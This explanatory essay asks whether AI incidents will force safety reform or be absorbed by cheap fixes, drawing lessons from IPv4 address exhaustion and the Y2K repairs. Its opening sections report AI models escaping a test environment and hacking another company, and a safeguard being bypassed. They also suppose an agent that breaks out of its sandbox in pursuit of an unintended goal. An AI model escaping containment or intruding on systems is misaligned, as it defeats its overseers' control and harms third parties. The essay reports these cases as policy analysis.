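# Will AI incidents force safety reforms or be absorbed by cheap workarounds?

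## What a forcing event is, and how to tell reform from a workaround

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system causes harm or comes close to causing it, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice or a software agent breaking into a computer it had no permission to enter. Many people who work on AI safety expect that a frightening enough incident will make governments and companies accept safety rules they have resisted despite years of argument. That expectation is a theory of change, meaning an account of how a group expects its actions to achieve its goal. In this case, they expect a public incident to frighten voters and officials, and legislators to then pass the measures that researchers had already been recommending.

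### The belief that a crisis will bring action

The belief that it takes a crisis to force reform surfaced in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported that earlier warnings had moved neither the public nor governments, and that some security experts had thought it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI", after the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania, to put enough pressure on policymakers. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* states the belief more flatly: "Nothing spurs Congress into action like a crisis."

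Some people who expect an AI disaster have come to hope for one. *Warning shots*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter The Real AI, says many people have expressed this hope and calls it grim. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for pausing AI development, had already attacked it as a fantasy of easy support, as the title of Elmore's *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (2025) suggests. According to NDTV's *“Chernobyl-Scale Disaster” Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, the head of one AI company privately told Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, that a Chernobyl-scale disaster would be the best case because it would get governments to regulate. This secondhand account of one unnamed executive's view is weak evidence of what the industry thinks.

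According to Russell, the heads of the main AI companies want regulation instead of simply slowing down because they would like to "disarm" but cannot do it "unilaterally" (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). Rivals would take their place and investors would throw them out. On this view, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are waiting for somebody to stop all of them at once, and a crisis looks like the most likely way to make that happen.

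### The terms

A **forcing event** is an event that people expect to leave them no practical choice but to make a change they have put off. That expectation can turn out to be wrong, so it has to be checked. Some forcing events arrive without notice, while others have dates known decades in advance.

A **warning shot** is an AI incident, short of catastrophe, that people take as evidence of a much larger danger. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) instead defines it as an AI emergency, possibly a catastrophic one, that makes the world much more aware of the risks. The research group AI Impacts has collected several rival definitions, including one that no AI incident so far would meet because it requires a global catastrophe.

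The pseudonymous essayist Gwern makes a more basic objection in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, arguing that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, nothing very bad happened, so one observer sees a sign of worse to come where another sees a minor bug that an engineer can patch by the afternoon. People who promise to take a risk seriously once they see a warning shot are therefore promising to be convinced by whatever convinces them. If Gwern is right, nobody can predict the response to an incident from the incident alone, because the response depends on who is looking and what they already believe.

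The same problem affects the **near miss**, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not because of luck or late action. In Gwern's Cold War example, two people review the same occasions on which commanders nearly launched nuclear weapons. One concludes that the world was lucky, and the other concludes that the danger was overblown because no city was destroyed.

A **workaround** is a cheap local fix that removes the immediate trouble but leaves its cause in place. **Systemic reform** is a lasting change that binds all the relevant parties and acts on the cause. Suppose a town's old pipes leach lead into the drinking water. A household that puts a filter on its kitchen tap has a workaround. Its own water is clean by evening, but the pipes are no better and the family next door is still drinking lead. If the town requires every owner to replace lead pipes and sends inspectors to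 check, that is systemic reform, which costs far more and takes years.

Suppose a landlord fits a filter in his own flat but not in his tenants' flats. The tenants bear an **externalised cost**, meaning harm or expense that one person's choice imposes on others. The landlord is the only person in the building who could replace the pipes, but he no longer has a reason of his own to care about them.

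### From shock to law

Political scientists have studied for decades how a shock leads to a law, and their findings should worry anyone counting on a shock to produce one. The standard account comes from John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which builds on an older "garbage can" model of how organisations make decisions. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that in this older model, problems, solutions, people and occasions for a decision exist separately and come together in ways that are hard to foresee.

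Kingdon applied the idea to government and described three separate streams of activity:

- The problem stream holds the many conditions that compete for officials' attention.
- The policy stream holds proposals, which specialists often draft long before anyone in power asks for them.
- The politics stream holds the party balance, the preferences of interest groups and the national mood as politicians read it.

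A **policy window** is a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, so that a law can pass. In a survey of research on Kingdon's policy-window framework, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis write that he meant it for ambiguous situations, in which people can think about the same problem in more than one way. AI incidents fit that description fairly well.

An incident mainly affects the problem stream. It may also shift the public mood, but it does not produce a bill or change who holds office. By June 2026, for example, the hacking ability of Mythos, a new Anthropic model, had alarmed US national security officials. Kahn and Forlini reported that President Trump's executive order that month still only invited companies to submit models for testing before release, and expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

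Kingdon called the push that brings a problem to officials' notice a "focusing event", and applied the term to disasters, powerful symbols and even policymakers' personal experiences. Thomas Birkland (2018) argued that this was too broad. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes his much narrower 1997 definition, in which a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals possible future harm, and that harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or community of interest. Policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time.

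Under this definition, an event can qualify by revealing a possible future harm, so an AI near miss can be a focusing event even if nobody was hurt. The requirement that everyone learns of the event at once is harder to meet when the company whose system failed is the first to know, since it may have days or weeks to prepare an explanation and a fix before the public hears anything. Birkland's word "potential" matters because nobody can say beforehand how much attention an event will get, and many disasters never set off the mobilisation needed to change an agenda.

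A forcing event need not be sudden, as a focusing event is in Birkland's sense. When engineers have charted a shortage for twenty years, the warnings come from what Kingdon called indicators, statistics that track a worsening problem. But the line between focusing events and indicators is blurry. DeLeo and colleagues point out that indicators which accumulate fast enough can reach the agenda suddenly, much as a disaster does, and give the 2014 Ebola epidemic as an example.

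Events are more likely to force reform when they are severe or sudden. Suddenness helps partly because officials can avoid blame by calling the harm unforeseeable and attributing it to chance. That excuse isn't available for an AI incident that researchers have been predicting for years. One-off events tend not to create an opportunity for reform, because experience of the same problem has to accumulate first. People must also be able to tell that AI was responsible. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers a pandemic that someone started with AI help. Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19, and tracing an outbreak to a chatbot's advice would be even harder.

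Even intense public attention does not guarantee a new law. School shootings in the United States command enormous attention but seldom change policy, because each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem. The Exxon Valdez oil spill, by contrast, broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which substantially changed how the country prevents and responds to spills. The two cases differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot isolate what caused the different outcomes.

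### Three tests of reform

Governments and companies nearly always do something after a shock, so a response alone is very little evidence of reform. Even a new statute may be weak evidence. DeLeo and colleagues caution that passing one doesn't show that anybody has learned anything, since many such laws only send more money to existing institutions and leave the old policy unchanged. A response counts as systemic reform only if it passes three tests.

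**Does it bind everyone?** A rule has to cover every party whose conduct could cause the same trouble again. If Russell is right about the race between AI companies, one company's promise to be careful mostly sends business to its competitors, and the company will be under pressure to break the promise as soon as keeping it requires a sacrifice.

**Does it act on the cause?** Barnett and Scher draw the same distinction when they say they want the world to come out of an AI emergency with "robust solutions rather than shallow, local patches". This test can be difficult to apply because people disagree about the cause. Suppose an AI agent gets out of a sandbox, the sealed environment in which a company tests it. Closing the hole it used is a real repair if the hole was the cause, but a workaround if the cause was that the agent pursued a goal its makers never intended, because its successor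 will look for another hole. Policy scholars draw a related line between learning whether the existing tools work, which they call instrumental learning, and learning whether people had understood the problem correctly, which they call social learning.

**Does it last once attention fades?** In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs described how the public becomes alarmed about a problem, learns what solving it would cost, and gradually loses interest. A measure that depends on continued alarm will weaken as that interest fades. One with a budget, staff and legal force, like the 1990 oil spill law, has a better chance of lasting.

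A forceful response can still fall short of reform. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Mythos and its public version, Fable, after Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic had to switch both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls two weeks later, once Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards and agreed to help build a shared scale for grading such failures. Kahn and Forlini describe this as one of the more assertive steps the government had taken, but it bound only one company, and only for those two weeks. Few responses clearly pass or fail all three tests, so it is usually more informative to say which ones a measure fails.

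A workaround is the right answer when it is cheap and leaves little harm. If only a handful of houses in the town have lead pipes, and a cheap filter removes nearly all the lead, then digging up every street would waste money that the town could spend on fixing a greater danger. But the count of remaining harm has to include harm to people who had no say in the choice, and harm that will come later because the cause is still there and perhaps growing.

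### Four questions to put to every case

People expected a forced change when the internet began to run out of IPv4 addresses (the numbers that identify connected devices), when older software approached the year 2000, and when cryptographers broke SHA-1, a standard method of fingerprinting digital files. They had similar expectations after the accident at Three Mile Island and the AI incidents up to December 2026. We can use four questions to compare these different events.

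**Who bore the cost?** People fix what hurts them, and an externalised cost hurts somebody else. A cost that falls on everyone equally may not change behaviour either, as a game-theory model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows. A simplified version goes as follows. Two companies race to build a powerful AI. The winner gets a prize W and the runner-up gets S, which is close to nothing. With probability p the technology causes a disaster that costs each of them D, whoever built it. Then:

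- leading is worth W − pD
- following is worth S − pD
- the advantage of leading is W − S

Because D has dropped out, a warning shot that raises D by convincing both companies that a disaster would be far worse than they had thought doesn't change their reason to race. It can even speed up the race. If each company believes its own system is safer than its rival's, p is smaller when it leads, so a larger D makes leading more attractive. The paper concludes that a warning shot works only if it is severe enough to bring in outside liability or some other change to the payoffs. This result assumes that a disaster affects both companies equally. Customers leaving the company at fault would also break that symmetry, without any legislation.

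**Was there a fixed date?** When nobody can move a deadline, everyone knows when the work must be finished and can see any delay. Without a fixed deadline, waiting another year always looks reasonable, and each party can hope that the others will go first.

**Could one party adopt a cheap workaround alone?** A household can put a filter on its tap without anyone's permission. When such a fix exists, those with the most money and skill can protect themselves early, so the campaign for reform loses the people it most needs. When a fix works only if everybody adopts it together, people have to negotiate.

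**Could a gatekeeper compel the rest?** A gatekeeper is a party, such as a government or a bank, that others depend on and that can refuse to deal with those who do not change. If the banks in the town stopped lending on houses with lead pipes, owners who had ignored the health warnings for years would start replacing the pipes, and the council would not have to pass a law.

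## IPv4 exhaustion: a predicted shortage absorbed by address sharing

Engineers predicted the shortage of IPv4 addresses twenty years in advance and agreed on a replacement, IPv6, long before the shortage arrived. Most networks coped by sharing IPv4 addresses instead, and in 2026 about half of internet users have IPv6.

### A shortage forecast in 1990

An IP address is the number used to deliver data to the right place on the internet. Computers send data in small packets, each carrying the addresses of its sender and destination. IPv4, the version of the Internet Protocol used as the internet grew, has 32-bit addresses. Each bit is 0 or 1, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible addresses. People usually write an address as four numbers from 0 to 255, such as 198.76.29.7.

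The internet was tiny in 1990 but doubling in size every year, as Geoff Huston recalls in *The IPv6 transition* (2024). Huston is chief scientist at APNIC, which hands out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. At an August 1990 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, Frank Solensky of the networking company Racal-Interlan showed that address use was growing exponentially and projected when addresses would run out if the growth continued. *When did "32" bits for IP register as "not enough"?* (Bradner, 2019) quotes the proceedings of that meeting.

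Organisations were taking Class B addresses faster than others because addresses came in blocks of fixed sizes. A Class C block held 256 addresses and a Class B block held 65,536, with no size in between, so a company with 2,000 computers would ask for a Class B block and leave most of it idle. According to ICANNWiki, Class B blocks were forecast to run out in March 1994. *The Problem of Being Permanent* (Bradner, 1995) reports that the IETF also heard a separate prediction that the whole 32-bit address space would run out soon afterwards.

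The IETF dealt with the urgent problem by abolishing the fixed classes, so that registries could match each block to the applicant's needs. This change and stricter rationing postponed the crisis from two years away to more than a decade away. In 1994 an IETF working group projected that IPv4 addresses would run out between 2005 and 2011, a forecast that APNIC (2023) called remarkably perceptive.

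The long-term solution was IPv6, a new version of the protocol with 128-bit addresses, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ addresses, enough to give every device its own. *Internet Protocol, Version 6 (IPv6) Specification* (Deering and Hinden, 1995) set out a first version in December 1995. Deering and Hinden replaced it in December 1998 with what Huston counts as the first complete specification. The plan was for every network to add IPv6 alongside IPv4, an arrangement called dual-stack, and to switch IPv4 off once they all had, before the IPv4 addresses ran out.

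The central pool of IPv4 addresses ran out on 3 February 2011, when the last blocks went to the five regional registries (Lee, 2026, *Final IPv4 addresses to be issued within months, NRO warns*). APNIC, the Asia-Pacific registry, exhausted its general stock that April. In 2012 only 0.5% of users had IPv6.

Networks that already had addresses kept them when the pool emptied, so nothing broke. The shortage hurt only networks that wanted to grow, and it reached them at different times because the regional registries ran down their stocks in different years, the last in 2021. So although the forecast was accurate, no network faced a deadline to prepare.

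### How many devices share one address

Most networks dealt with the shortage by using network address translation, or NAT. Egevang and Francis proposed it in *The IP Network Address Translator (NAT)* (1994) as a short-term measure to hold down demand for addresses while others worked on a new protocol. Only a small fraction of the computers inside a company communicate with the outside world at any one time, so the company could give its computers private addresses that other companies also used, and keep a small stock of public addresses for outside traffic. In their example, a computer with the private address 10.33.96.5 sends a packet, and the router at the edge of the company's network replaces that address with the public address 198.76.29.7. When the reply comes back, the router reverses the swap.

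In that design each computer still tied up a whole public address while it was communicating with the outside. Later translators saved far more by using port numbers as well. A port is a 16-bit number in each packet that shows which of a computer's many connections the packet belongs to, much as a flat number picks out one home in a building. In a household with one public address, the process works like this:

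1. A laptop requests a web page and sends a packet from its private address, using port 50000.
2. The home router replaces the private address with the household's public one and picks a free port, say 61001. It records in a table that port 61001 now stands for the laptop's port 50000.
3. The website sends its reply to the public address at port 61001, without ever seeing the laptop's own address.
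4. The router looks up 61001 in its table, restores the laptop's address and port, and passes the packet on.

If a phone in the same house also uses port 50000, the router gives it a different outside port, say 61002, so the replies do not get mixed up. The router drops unsolicited incoming packets because they match nothing in the table.

Carrier-grade NAT extends address sharing from one household to many. An internet provider without enough public addresses for all its customers gives each household a private address and runs a large translator of its own. Traffic then passes through two translators, and different households appear to the rest of the internet under the same public address.

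Port numbers limit how many customers can share an address. A port number has 16 bits, which allows 65,536 ports, and engineers conventionally keep the lowest 1,024 for standard services, leaving 64,512. If a provider sets aside 2,000 ports for each customer, one address serves about 32 customers. At 1,000 ports each, it serves about 64. A provider with a million customers would need 31,250 public addresses in the first case and 15,625 in the second. Smaller allotments save addresses, but a single web page can open dozens of connections, and some things will fail to load for a busy household that runs out of ports. Providers can fit more customers on each address by assigning ports only when they are needed, since most customers are idle most of the time.

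In APNIC's *IP addresses through 2025* (2026), Huston estimates that 30 billion connected devices share about 3 billion IPv4 addresses. Address translation solved the immediate problem for the networks that installed it but did not change the cause, IPv4's 32-bit address length.

### Why IPv6 lost the race of incentives

A device that has only IPv6 cannot communicate directly with one that has only IPv4. The designers saw no way round this, because older equipment has no room for a longer address. A network that adopted IPv6 in 2000 therefore still needed IPv4 to reach almost everybody else, and had to pay for running both. It got very little in return. IPv6 was no faster or more secure than IPv4, and its main benefit, protection against a future address shortage, depended on most other networks adopting it too.

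Each group also had a good reason to wait for the others. Developers saw no point in adapting their applications until operating systems supported IPv6, operating-system makers saw no point in supporting it until internet providers carried it, and providers had no customers who could use it. The makers of the main operating systems eventually went first, but Huston thinks this may have delayed the transition by some years. Their users now had IPv6 but were surrounded by IPv4 networks, and the tools for carrying IPv6 traffic across those networks worked badly. One tool, 6to4, failed on 20 to 30% of connections and another, Teredo, on about 40%, and people blamed the failures on IPv6 itself.

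NAT avoided these problems because a company could install it quickly and benefit right away, whatever the rest of the world did. Egevang and Francis had said its huge advantage was that it required no changes to the computers inside the network or the routers outside it. People will usually choose a cheap fix they can adopt alone over one that works only when everyone adopts it.

Timing further delayed the move to IPv6. From 1995 to 2005, network engineers were struggling to keep up with growth, and IPv4 addresses were still available, so engineers could keep postponing IPv6. Smartphones then brought billions of new devices, the situation for which the IETF had designed IPv6. But the economics of third-generation (3G) mobile networks made it impractical to run both protocols, so operators connected the first wave of phones with IPv4 and soon with NAT.

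Some engineers at the IETF disliked NAT so much that the organisation resisted writing standards for it. Huston suggests that it may have feared making NAT respectable. Manufacturers built NAT devices anyway, and without a common standard the devices behaved differently. Developers of video call and game software then had to work out which kind of device their traffic was passing through. The IETF's resistance made NAT harder for them to work with and did not slow its spread.

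Websites can share addresses too. When a browser opens an encrypted connection, it can now send the name of the site it is requesting, so one machine with one address can host many sites. This eased the shortage for servers, where NAT helped less.

Nobody could order the remaining networks to adopt IPv6. In a reply to a reader, Huston writes that nobody is in charge of the internet, which commercial companies shape as they compete for customers. The registries could refuse to issue new IPv4 addresses, and eventually had to, but they had no power over how a network used the ones it already held. A popular website could have turned away visitors who lacked IPv6, but in 2011 it would have lost nearly all of them.

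### What an address costs

Once the registries had few addresses left to give, they let holders transfer theirs to one another, and a market developed. Huston tracks prices using the records of one broker, IPv4.Global. Before 2016 an address cost just under $10. The price had doubled by 2019, then rose during the pandemic to between $45 and $60 at the end of 2021. It has since fallen to a mean of about $22 in the weeks up to 10 January 2026. Large blocks averaged just under $10 an address by February, according to CircleID's *IPv4 market enters 2026 with softer prices but durable demand* (2026).

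These sums are small when customers share addresses. If 32 customers share an address bought for $22, the one-time cost is about 69 cents per customer. At $60 an address, it would have been less than $2. Providers also have to pay for the translators and the staff time to run them, but the price of addresses alone gave an established provider little reason to rebuild its network.

Huston points out that high prices encourage NAT as well as the move to IPv6 that some commentators had expected, because NAT is also a substitute for buying addresses. He attributes much of the rise and fall in prices to large data-centre companies, above all Amazon, which bought heavily for its cloud customers and stopped buying once it had enough. IPv6 probably helped to bring prices down too. Most applications use it where they can, which reduces the traffic going through NAT and the number of IPv4 addresses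 a provider needs. The falling price is good evidence that the shortage has eased, but not of how much NAT and IPv6 each contributed.

The market did little to even out the distribution of IPv4 addresses. At the start of 2026, organisations in the United States held 1.6 billion, or 4.67 per resident, while India had 0.03 per resident. Early organisations had received their blocks under older, more generous rules, and latecomers had to buy addresses from them, share each address among more users or try IPv6.

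### The costs that fell on others

A provider that installs carrier-grade NAT pays for the equipment, but the system also causes problems for others, including the police. Egevang and Francis warned in 1994 that address translation would make attackers harder to trace because it hides the individual computer's address. Carrier-grade NAT extends this problem to whole neighbourhoods. When 32 households share an address, a police officer who has only the address and the date cannot tell which household was involved. To narrow them down, the officer also needs the port number and the exact time, and the provider must have recorded who was using each port.

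Customers who share an address can be penalised for their neighbours' behaviour. A website that receives a flood of requests from one address may be dealing with a malicious program or with dozens of ordinary people sharing it through an address translator. One reader of Huston's 2024 article reports that services ban users or make them keep solving puzzles to prove that they are human. This single account doesn't show how often that happens.

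Peer-to-peer software, which connects users' devices directly instead of through a company's servers, also became harder to write. Translators drop unsolicited packets, so two users both behind translators usually need a server to help them connect. Another of Huston's readers argues that this has given a few very large companies control of the internet. Huston shares some of that frustration but attributes the concentration to commercial competition more broadly.

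This harm is easy to underestimate because everything popular on the internet today works behind a translator. Huston notes in his 2026 review that people stopped using applications that could not. Nobody can count the programs that developers never wrote because most of their users would have been unreachable.

### IPv6 in 2026

In data going back to 2008, the share of Google's users who connect over IPv6 first passed half on 28 March 2026, when it reached 50.10% (Ford, 2026, *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority*). APNIC's measurement in April was 42%. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) attributes most of the gap to how the two organisations count. Google counts users of its own services, while APNIC runs small tests inside online advertisements and weights each country's result, including India's and China's, by its number of internet users. The true figure is probably between the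 two.

The network engineer Randy Bush gives a much lower number in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6* (Bush, 2026). He objects that Google's statistic reflects people watching YouTube, and that IPv6 makes up only about 10% of the traffic at a large exchange in Seattle where networks meet. But companies such as Google and Meta, which have adopted IPv6, keep copies of popular videos and updates close to users, so much of that traffic never crosses an exchange.

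IPv6 use varies widely by country. Ford puts it at 73% in France and 72% in India, but 10% in Spain and 4% in Egypt. In the United States, it hardly changed between mid-2019 and late 2024, by APNIC's measure.

Some mobile networks moved to IPv6 well before most fixed-line networks because their costs were different. Fourth-generation (4G) technology, unlike 3G, let an operator run both IPv4 and IPv6 at no additional cost. Reliance Jio, which built a new mobile network in India, had no old IPv4 equipment to keep in use and no large stock of IPv4 addresses, so IPv6 was the cheaper way to connect customers. Jio's example prompted India's other big providers to follow. Worldwide use of IPv6 rose from 0.5% in 2012 to 17.4% at the start of 2018.

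### Does the transition need to finish?

Huston doubts that it does. In 2024 he drew a straight line through APNIC's measurements since 2020 and found that it would reach 100% in late 2045. By then the internet would have run for thirty years without giving every device its own address, as IPv6 was meant to do. He asks why it should go back to unique addresses if it can manage without them for that long.

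His explanation is that names now do much of what addresses used to do. To play a film, a phone looks up the service by name, and the lookup system directs it to a nearby copy. The phone therefore doesn't need a permanent public address, and the film company doesn't need a separate address for each of its services. If that is right, providers are slow to adopt IPv6 because many of their customers no longer need what it offers, which would also explain the flat American figures.

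APNIC's article on the Google milestone takes the opposite view, that a reform can take a long time to reach 50% without having failed. The internet has no central command, and companies that had invested heavily in IPv4 were bound to keep using that equipment for as long as it was profitable. The article adds that people who think IPv4 is working fine overlook the layers of translation needed to keep it going.

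As the reply says, IPv6 acts on the cause of the shortage and has spread too far into everyday equipment to fade away when attention moves on. But not everyone has to adopt it, which matters because the largest benefit comes only when networks can switch IPv4 off. In 2024 only 47% of the thousand most popular websites were reachable over IPv6, so a customer with a working IPv6 connection still needed a share of an IPv4 address to see the rest, and the provider still had to run the translator.

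The move to IPv6 shows no sign yet of speeding up. A reader of APNIC's article calculates that IPv6 use has risen by about ten percentage points every three years since 2018, on both APNIC's graph and Google's. At that pace, the remaining 58 points on APNIC's measure would take about seventeen years, which is close to Huston's estimate. Network operators interviewed for *The State of IPv4 and the Evolving Transfer Landscape*, from RIPE NCC, the registry for Europe and the Middle East, expected IPv4 to remain the main protocol for another decade or two.

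Huston is less certain than his question suggests. In his 2026 review, he writes that address translators cannot absorb growth forever. He thinks commercial pressure could still lead to networks that run on IPv6 alone, or could break the IPv4 internet into disconnected parts, and he guesses that the network will become highly fragmented.

Running out of addresses did have some effect. Providers began to take IPv6 seriously only in 2011, when the central pool of IPv4 addresses emptied, although 4G arrived at about the same time and it is hard to separate the two effects. Still, most networks could share addresses instead of adopting IPv6, and many still do, 36 years after engineers forecast the shortage in 1990. The delay was tolerable because sharing an address is mostly a nuisance. It would have been much worse if harm had been growing while networks relied on address translation.

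## Y2K: a fixed deadline that forced a worldwide repair

The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, had an exact date, unlike the shortage of IPv4 addresses, which reached networks at different times and gave none of them a deadline. Many computers stored years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 they would read 00 as 1900. Governments and companies repaired a vast number of systems before that day. Few serious failures followed, and experts still disagree about how much of the work was necessary.

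### How two digits went wrong

Programmers in the 1960s shortened years such as 1965 to 65 because storage was expensive and data often came on punched cards with only 80 columns. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) quotes one of them, Alan Greenspan, who was chairing the US Federal Reserve by 1998. He reportedly told Congress that year that programmers had never imagined their work would last more than a few years.

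To see what goes wrong, take a bank program that subtracts the year of a deposit from the current year to work out the interest. A customer deposits $1,000 in 1997 at 5% simple interest:

- In 1999, the program calculates 99 − 97 = 2 years, and the interest is $100.
- In 2000, it calculates 00 − 97 = −97 years, and the interest is −$4,850. The right answer is 3 years and $150.

Real errors looked much like this. In January 2000, a video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 because its computer calculated that a film was 100 years overdue. As far back as 1992, a school in Minnesota invited 104-year-old Mary Bandar to join a class of four-year-olds because her birth year was recorded as "88" and 92 − 88 is 4.

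Banks and insurers knew that their programs used dates, but nobody knew how many of the chips inside lifts, factory machines and power stations did. John Koskinen, who coordinated the US government's work as chair of the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, put the number of such chips at 30 to 50 billion in the Office of International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000). Even the manufacturers could not tell him how many would fail. In a 1998 news clip in Retro Report's *From Y2K to 2038*, the economist Ed Yardeni puts the chance of a global recession at 40%.

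### What the repairs cost

Shortly before the deadline, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* put total US spending at about $100 billion, or $365 per resident, which is the standard American figure. Two research firms gave higher estimates, with International Data Corporation at $134 billion and the Gartner Group at $150 to $225 billion, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000).

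Worldwide estimates are much less reliable. The often-repeated range of $300 to $600 billion came from early forecasts, which Koskinen described as "pretty much guesses". He thought $200 billion was more likely, assuming the United States accounted for about half of the total. International Data Corporation estimated $320 billion, and a *Newsweek* journalist $500 billion. Organisations would have spent some of this money on computers anyway, since many replaced old systems they had planned to retire within two or three years.

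### Why organisations paid

Koskinen told RCR Wireless before the event, "The one advantage we have is that we know when it will happen." Most companies aimed to finish by December 1998 to leave a year for testing, so managers could see in time if they were falling behind. Nobody could postpone the year 2000, whereas a legislature can postpone a legal deadline, such as the start date of a new duty for AI developers. President Clinton announced in the White House's *Statement by the President* (1999) that 99.9% of the federal government's critical systems were ready, up from a fifth three years earlier.

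Much of the damage from a failure would also have fallen on the computer's owner. A company that could not send correct invoices would soon run short of money, and it could not count on its insurer to help. The Society of Actuaries' *The Untold Story of Risk and Insurance at the Dawn of the Millenium* describes disputes over whether ordinary policies covered the cost of Y2K repairs.

Owners did not bear all of the risk, however. A failure at a power or telephone company would have hurt its customers far more than the company. The U.S. Department of Commerce warned that firms left to themselves might make choices that suited them but harmed other people. It found that public scrutiny had led firms to spend more.

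Several gatekeepers put pressure on organisations that might otherwise have waited:

- **Auditors.** By 1997 most audit firms had told their clients to get their essential systems certified. Without that, the auditors might not be able to approve the accounts on the assumption that the business would survive.
- **Bank regulators.** In February and April 1997, two senators asked the six federal agencies that supervise American financial institutions how ready the industry was. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's 1999 report, says the replies raised serious questions, and hearings followed that July.
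- **The securities regulator.** In 1998, after Senator Robert Bennett introduced a bill on the subject, the Securities and Exchange Commission reminded public companies that the laws against fraud applied to what they told investors about Y2K. It also took action against brokers that failed to report on their readiness.
- **Large customers and partners.** Visa found that about 10% of card terminals rejected cards expiring in 2000. It asked its member banks to stop issuing such cards for the time being, then prepared to fine banks every month until their systems could handle them.

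Big companies also questioned their suppliers, and Bennett predicted a "flight to quality" as they dropped unprepared suppliers. Telephone companies assessed power companies, banks assessed telephone companies, and each published what it found. Multinationals did the same abroad, and the Senate committee later concluded that it had underestimated their influence on their host countries.

Congress passed two Y2K liability laws, neither of which imposed a general duty to make repairs. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of October 1998 protected companies that shared in good faith information about their readiness, so that one firm could warn another about a faulty product without inviting a lawsuit. The Y2K Act of July 1999 limited lawsuits over failures. According to FindLaw, it tied each defendant's damages to its share of the blame. Mulvin (2020), in *Distributing liability*,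 calls the 1999 law a major but temporary change to American liability law.

The second law, the Y2K Act, reduced one of the strongest pressures to repair, which was the fear of lawsuits. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that American companies feared juries, which tend to be hard on anyone who has knowingly ignored a small risk. An executive who advised waiting would have got little credit for the savings and all the blame for a breakdown. But the Act became law less than six months before the deadline, when most large organisations had already committed their money.

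### The thorough repair and the cheap one

The thorough repair was date expansion, which meant storing every year with four digits. An organisation had to change its programs, files and databases together, and coordinate the change with every organisation it exchanged dates with. This was expensive and needed a lot of testing, but it permanently removed the ambiguity.

The cheap repair was windowing, in which programmers left the two-digit years in the data and added a rule for working out the century. A typical rule treated 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. The bank program in the earlier example would read 00 as 2000 and 97 as 1997, and correctly calculate a difference of three years. It would work until 1 January 2020, when it would read the new year as 1920.

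An organisation could usually add such a rule to its own programs without asking anyone else to change their data. But two connected systems that used different windows could read the same date differently. If a manufacturer's window ran to 2019 and its supplier's to 2029, a contract with the end year "25" would end in 2025 on the supplier's computer and in 1925 on the manufacturer's.

Windowing seems to have been by far the more common choice. O'Gara (2020) quotes an estimate from *New Scientist* that 80% of the computers fixed in 1999 used it, though the quoted passage gives no basis for the figure. Koskinen credited windowing and similar techniques with helping to avert the shortage of programmers he had feared. Some organisations did even less and set their computers' clocks back. The Senate committee reported that most fixes outside the United States were temporary rollbacks of this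 kind, which would need permanent repair later.

Dylan Mulvin, the historian who studied the Y2K Act, told *New Scientist* that windowing was "the worst of all possible solutions" because it only postponed the problem. A commenter on Slashdot's *This Year's Y2K20 Bug Came Directly From 'A Lazy Fix'* defended it, saying that people expected to replace the software within twenty years. Greenspan's generation had wrongly assumed the same about its own programs.

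### When the windows ran out

Some of the windows closed in January 2020. *The Pull of the Present* (2020) quotes a *New Scientist* report of failures in Polish cash registers, the wrestling game WWE 2K20 and Splunk, a program companies use to search their computer records. The Splunk case is the clearest because another Slashdot commenter posted the code. The old version recognised two-digit years beginning with 9, 0 or 1, which covers 1990 to 2019. The repair added years beginning with 2, so the new window lasts until the end of 2029.

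New York City had the most visible breakdown. About 14,000 parking meters stopped accepting cards, and electricians had to visit each one. By 3 January they had repaired just over 1,750, according to the New York City DOT's *DOT Issues Update on Credit Card Payment Outage at Municipal Parking Meters* (2020). The manufacturer told NBC New York (2020) that an anti-fraud setting had disabled card payments after 1 January 2020, so this may not have been a windowing failure. Other date errors also occur around New Year. Sophos' *Is the Y2K bug alive after all?* describes one in which programmers use a Java code for the year that most of the current week falls in, which can assign the last days of December to the following year.

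Even if expired windows caused every one of these failures, the harm was small. Windowing had delayed the problem by twenty years at a fraction of the price of date expansion, and in that time many of the old systems had gone out of use. It was a good choice for a parking meter or a video game, but would be a poor one for a system that could kill people when its window ended, especially as nobody has a list of the windows still in use or when they end.

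### Was the work necessary?

Quiggin, an Australian economist who had doubted the scare before 2000, thinks most of the money was wasted. His best evidence is that those who did little had few problems. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only its critical systems. Much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing. Even in countries such as Britain and Australia, where officials had spent heavily on warnings and advice, unprepared small firms and schools reopened in January with few problems. In February 1999 about half of small and medium-sized American firms had not started Y2K work, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999).

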